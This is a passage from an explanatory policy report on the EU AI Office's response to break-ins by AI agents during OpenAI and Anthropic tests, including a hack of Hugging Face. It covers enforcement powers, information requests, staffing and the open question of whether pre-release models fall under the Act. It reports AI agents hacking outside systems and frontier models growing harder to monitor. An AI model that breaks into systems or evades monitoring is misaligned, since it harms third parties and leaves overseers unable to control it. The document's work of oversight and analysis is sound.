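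### Benifei's complaint

Brando Benifei, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, objected to how the EU had heard about the Hugging Face break-in. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," he said in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. They told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts can be true, because the duty is to report to the AI Office and does not entitle members of Parliament or the public to hear about an incident. Benifei's complaint is wrong if "we" includes the Commission, but fair as a description of what Parliament knew.

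The companies apparently chose to give this early warning. If Küsters is right about Article 2(8), another company could have kept a similar incident to itself, at least until the victim traced the attack. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report serious incidents in pre-market tests, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate procedure. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison is good because the most demanding tests of a model's dangerous abilities usually take place before release.

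### What the AI Office can do

The Commission exercises its powers over general-purpose models through the AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly intrusive powers, backed by fines.

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
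| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce risks must follow an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
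| 101 | Impose a fine | When a provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Before evaluating a model or issuing an order, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Binding commitments may suit a case like the Hugging Face break-in better than a fine, because OpenAI could commit to specific rules for isolating and monitoring its tests.

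Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is a breach in itself, with the same maximum fine as other breaches of the model rules.

None of these powers requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model. The Commission can act against a model it considers too dangerous, but it has to find the problem and make its case. Regnier warned on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases, but those powers apply to models that companies already offer. Withdrawal would not have affected OpenAI's prototype, which was never on sale.

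### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. It sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies.

The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, gives a better idea of what the AI Office wanted to know. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests show that the Office expects providers to have:

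- checked whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk
- drafted the necessary documentation
- appointed an EU representative
- signed the Code or found another way to comply with what its three chapters cover

Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler remarks that the title, "Simple request for information", undersold the contents.

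These requests followed the hacking incidents, but they seem more like a first inspection of the whole industry than an investigation of any one company. Christoph had recommended something similar in May, arguing that routine requests would reveal gaps before companies got used to them. Some providers did not receive a request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained that the Commission had already been talking closely with several developers in recent months.

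The AI Office also opened less formal sources of information in August. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider. The whistleblower tool could be especially useful for incidents in internal tests, which may leave no trace visible to outsiders.

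### The questions about the incidents

The requests specifically about the break-ins came in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use.

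In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions, based on a report by the news site Rapporteur:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor

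Four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Either the companies had not reported all of them, perhaps because they thought the Act did not cover some of them, or their earlier answers had left the total unclear. The question about changes in practice is the most useful legally because it concerns what the companies did after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

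The question about monitoring covers more than past incidents, because a risk assessment that depends on good monitoring can become less reliable even when nothing has gone wrong.

Both companies questioned in the Commission's first known inquiry into specific incidents are signatories of the Code, although the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other providers to expect more requests.

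### Too few people to check the answers

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees at the end of July, according to The Next Web. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who put the AI safety team at 38 and the whole AI Office at 145. The difference may come from the date or the method of counting. By either count, the AI Office had roughly one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August.

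The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office's enforcement work, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all the new staff supervised general-purpose models, the Office would be well short of the 160 people that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for this work by 2030. In May, five members of Parliament from different political groups, including Benifei, had warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks.

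More staff would not have solved every problem, because before August the AI Office could request access to a model but not require it. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June. Now that the Office can demand access, the shortage of staff matters more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, suggests that the Office concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since the first requests went to many firms whose models are far less capable than the leading ones.

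In an open letter in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers claim about their compute use and evaluation results. Two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. As Uuk summarises the letter, the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations. The signatories also called on the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

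The Hugging Face case supports the request for verification. Hugging Face could reconstruct what happened on its own systems, but nearly everything the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, but it chose these groups and agreed the terms with them. To find out how early OpenAI could have stopped the models, an official would need the company's internal logs and someone able to interpret them. Claims about compute are easier to check, but verifying an evaluation may mean running it again on a version of the model with few safeguards. The break-in showed that such a test is dangerous, so the AI Office would need very secure facilities as well as more staff.

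### Whether formal proceedings will follow

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents and had fined neither company under the AI Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

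Four months without a formal case is not especially slow. The duties for very large platforms under the Digital Services Act took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceedings within months, but Christoph notes that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. Political pressure could still slow this case, since Donald Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after the Commission fined Google under another digital law in July.

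In a formal case, the Commission would also have to take a public position on Article 2(8). If it accused OpenAI of failing to assess the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was probably on the market, it could leave open the hardest question, whether the Act covers models that a company never means to release. A case about the prototype would raise that question, and if the Commission lost in court, the AI Office might have no power over such models until lawmakers changed the Act.
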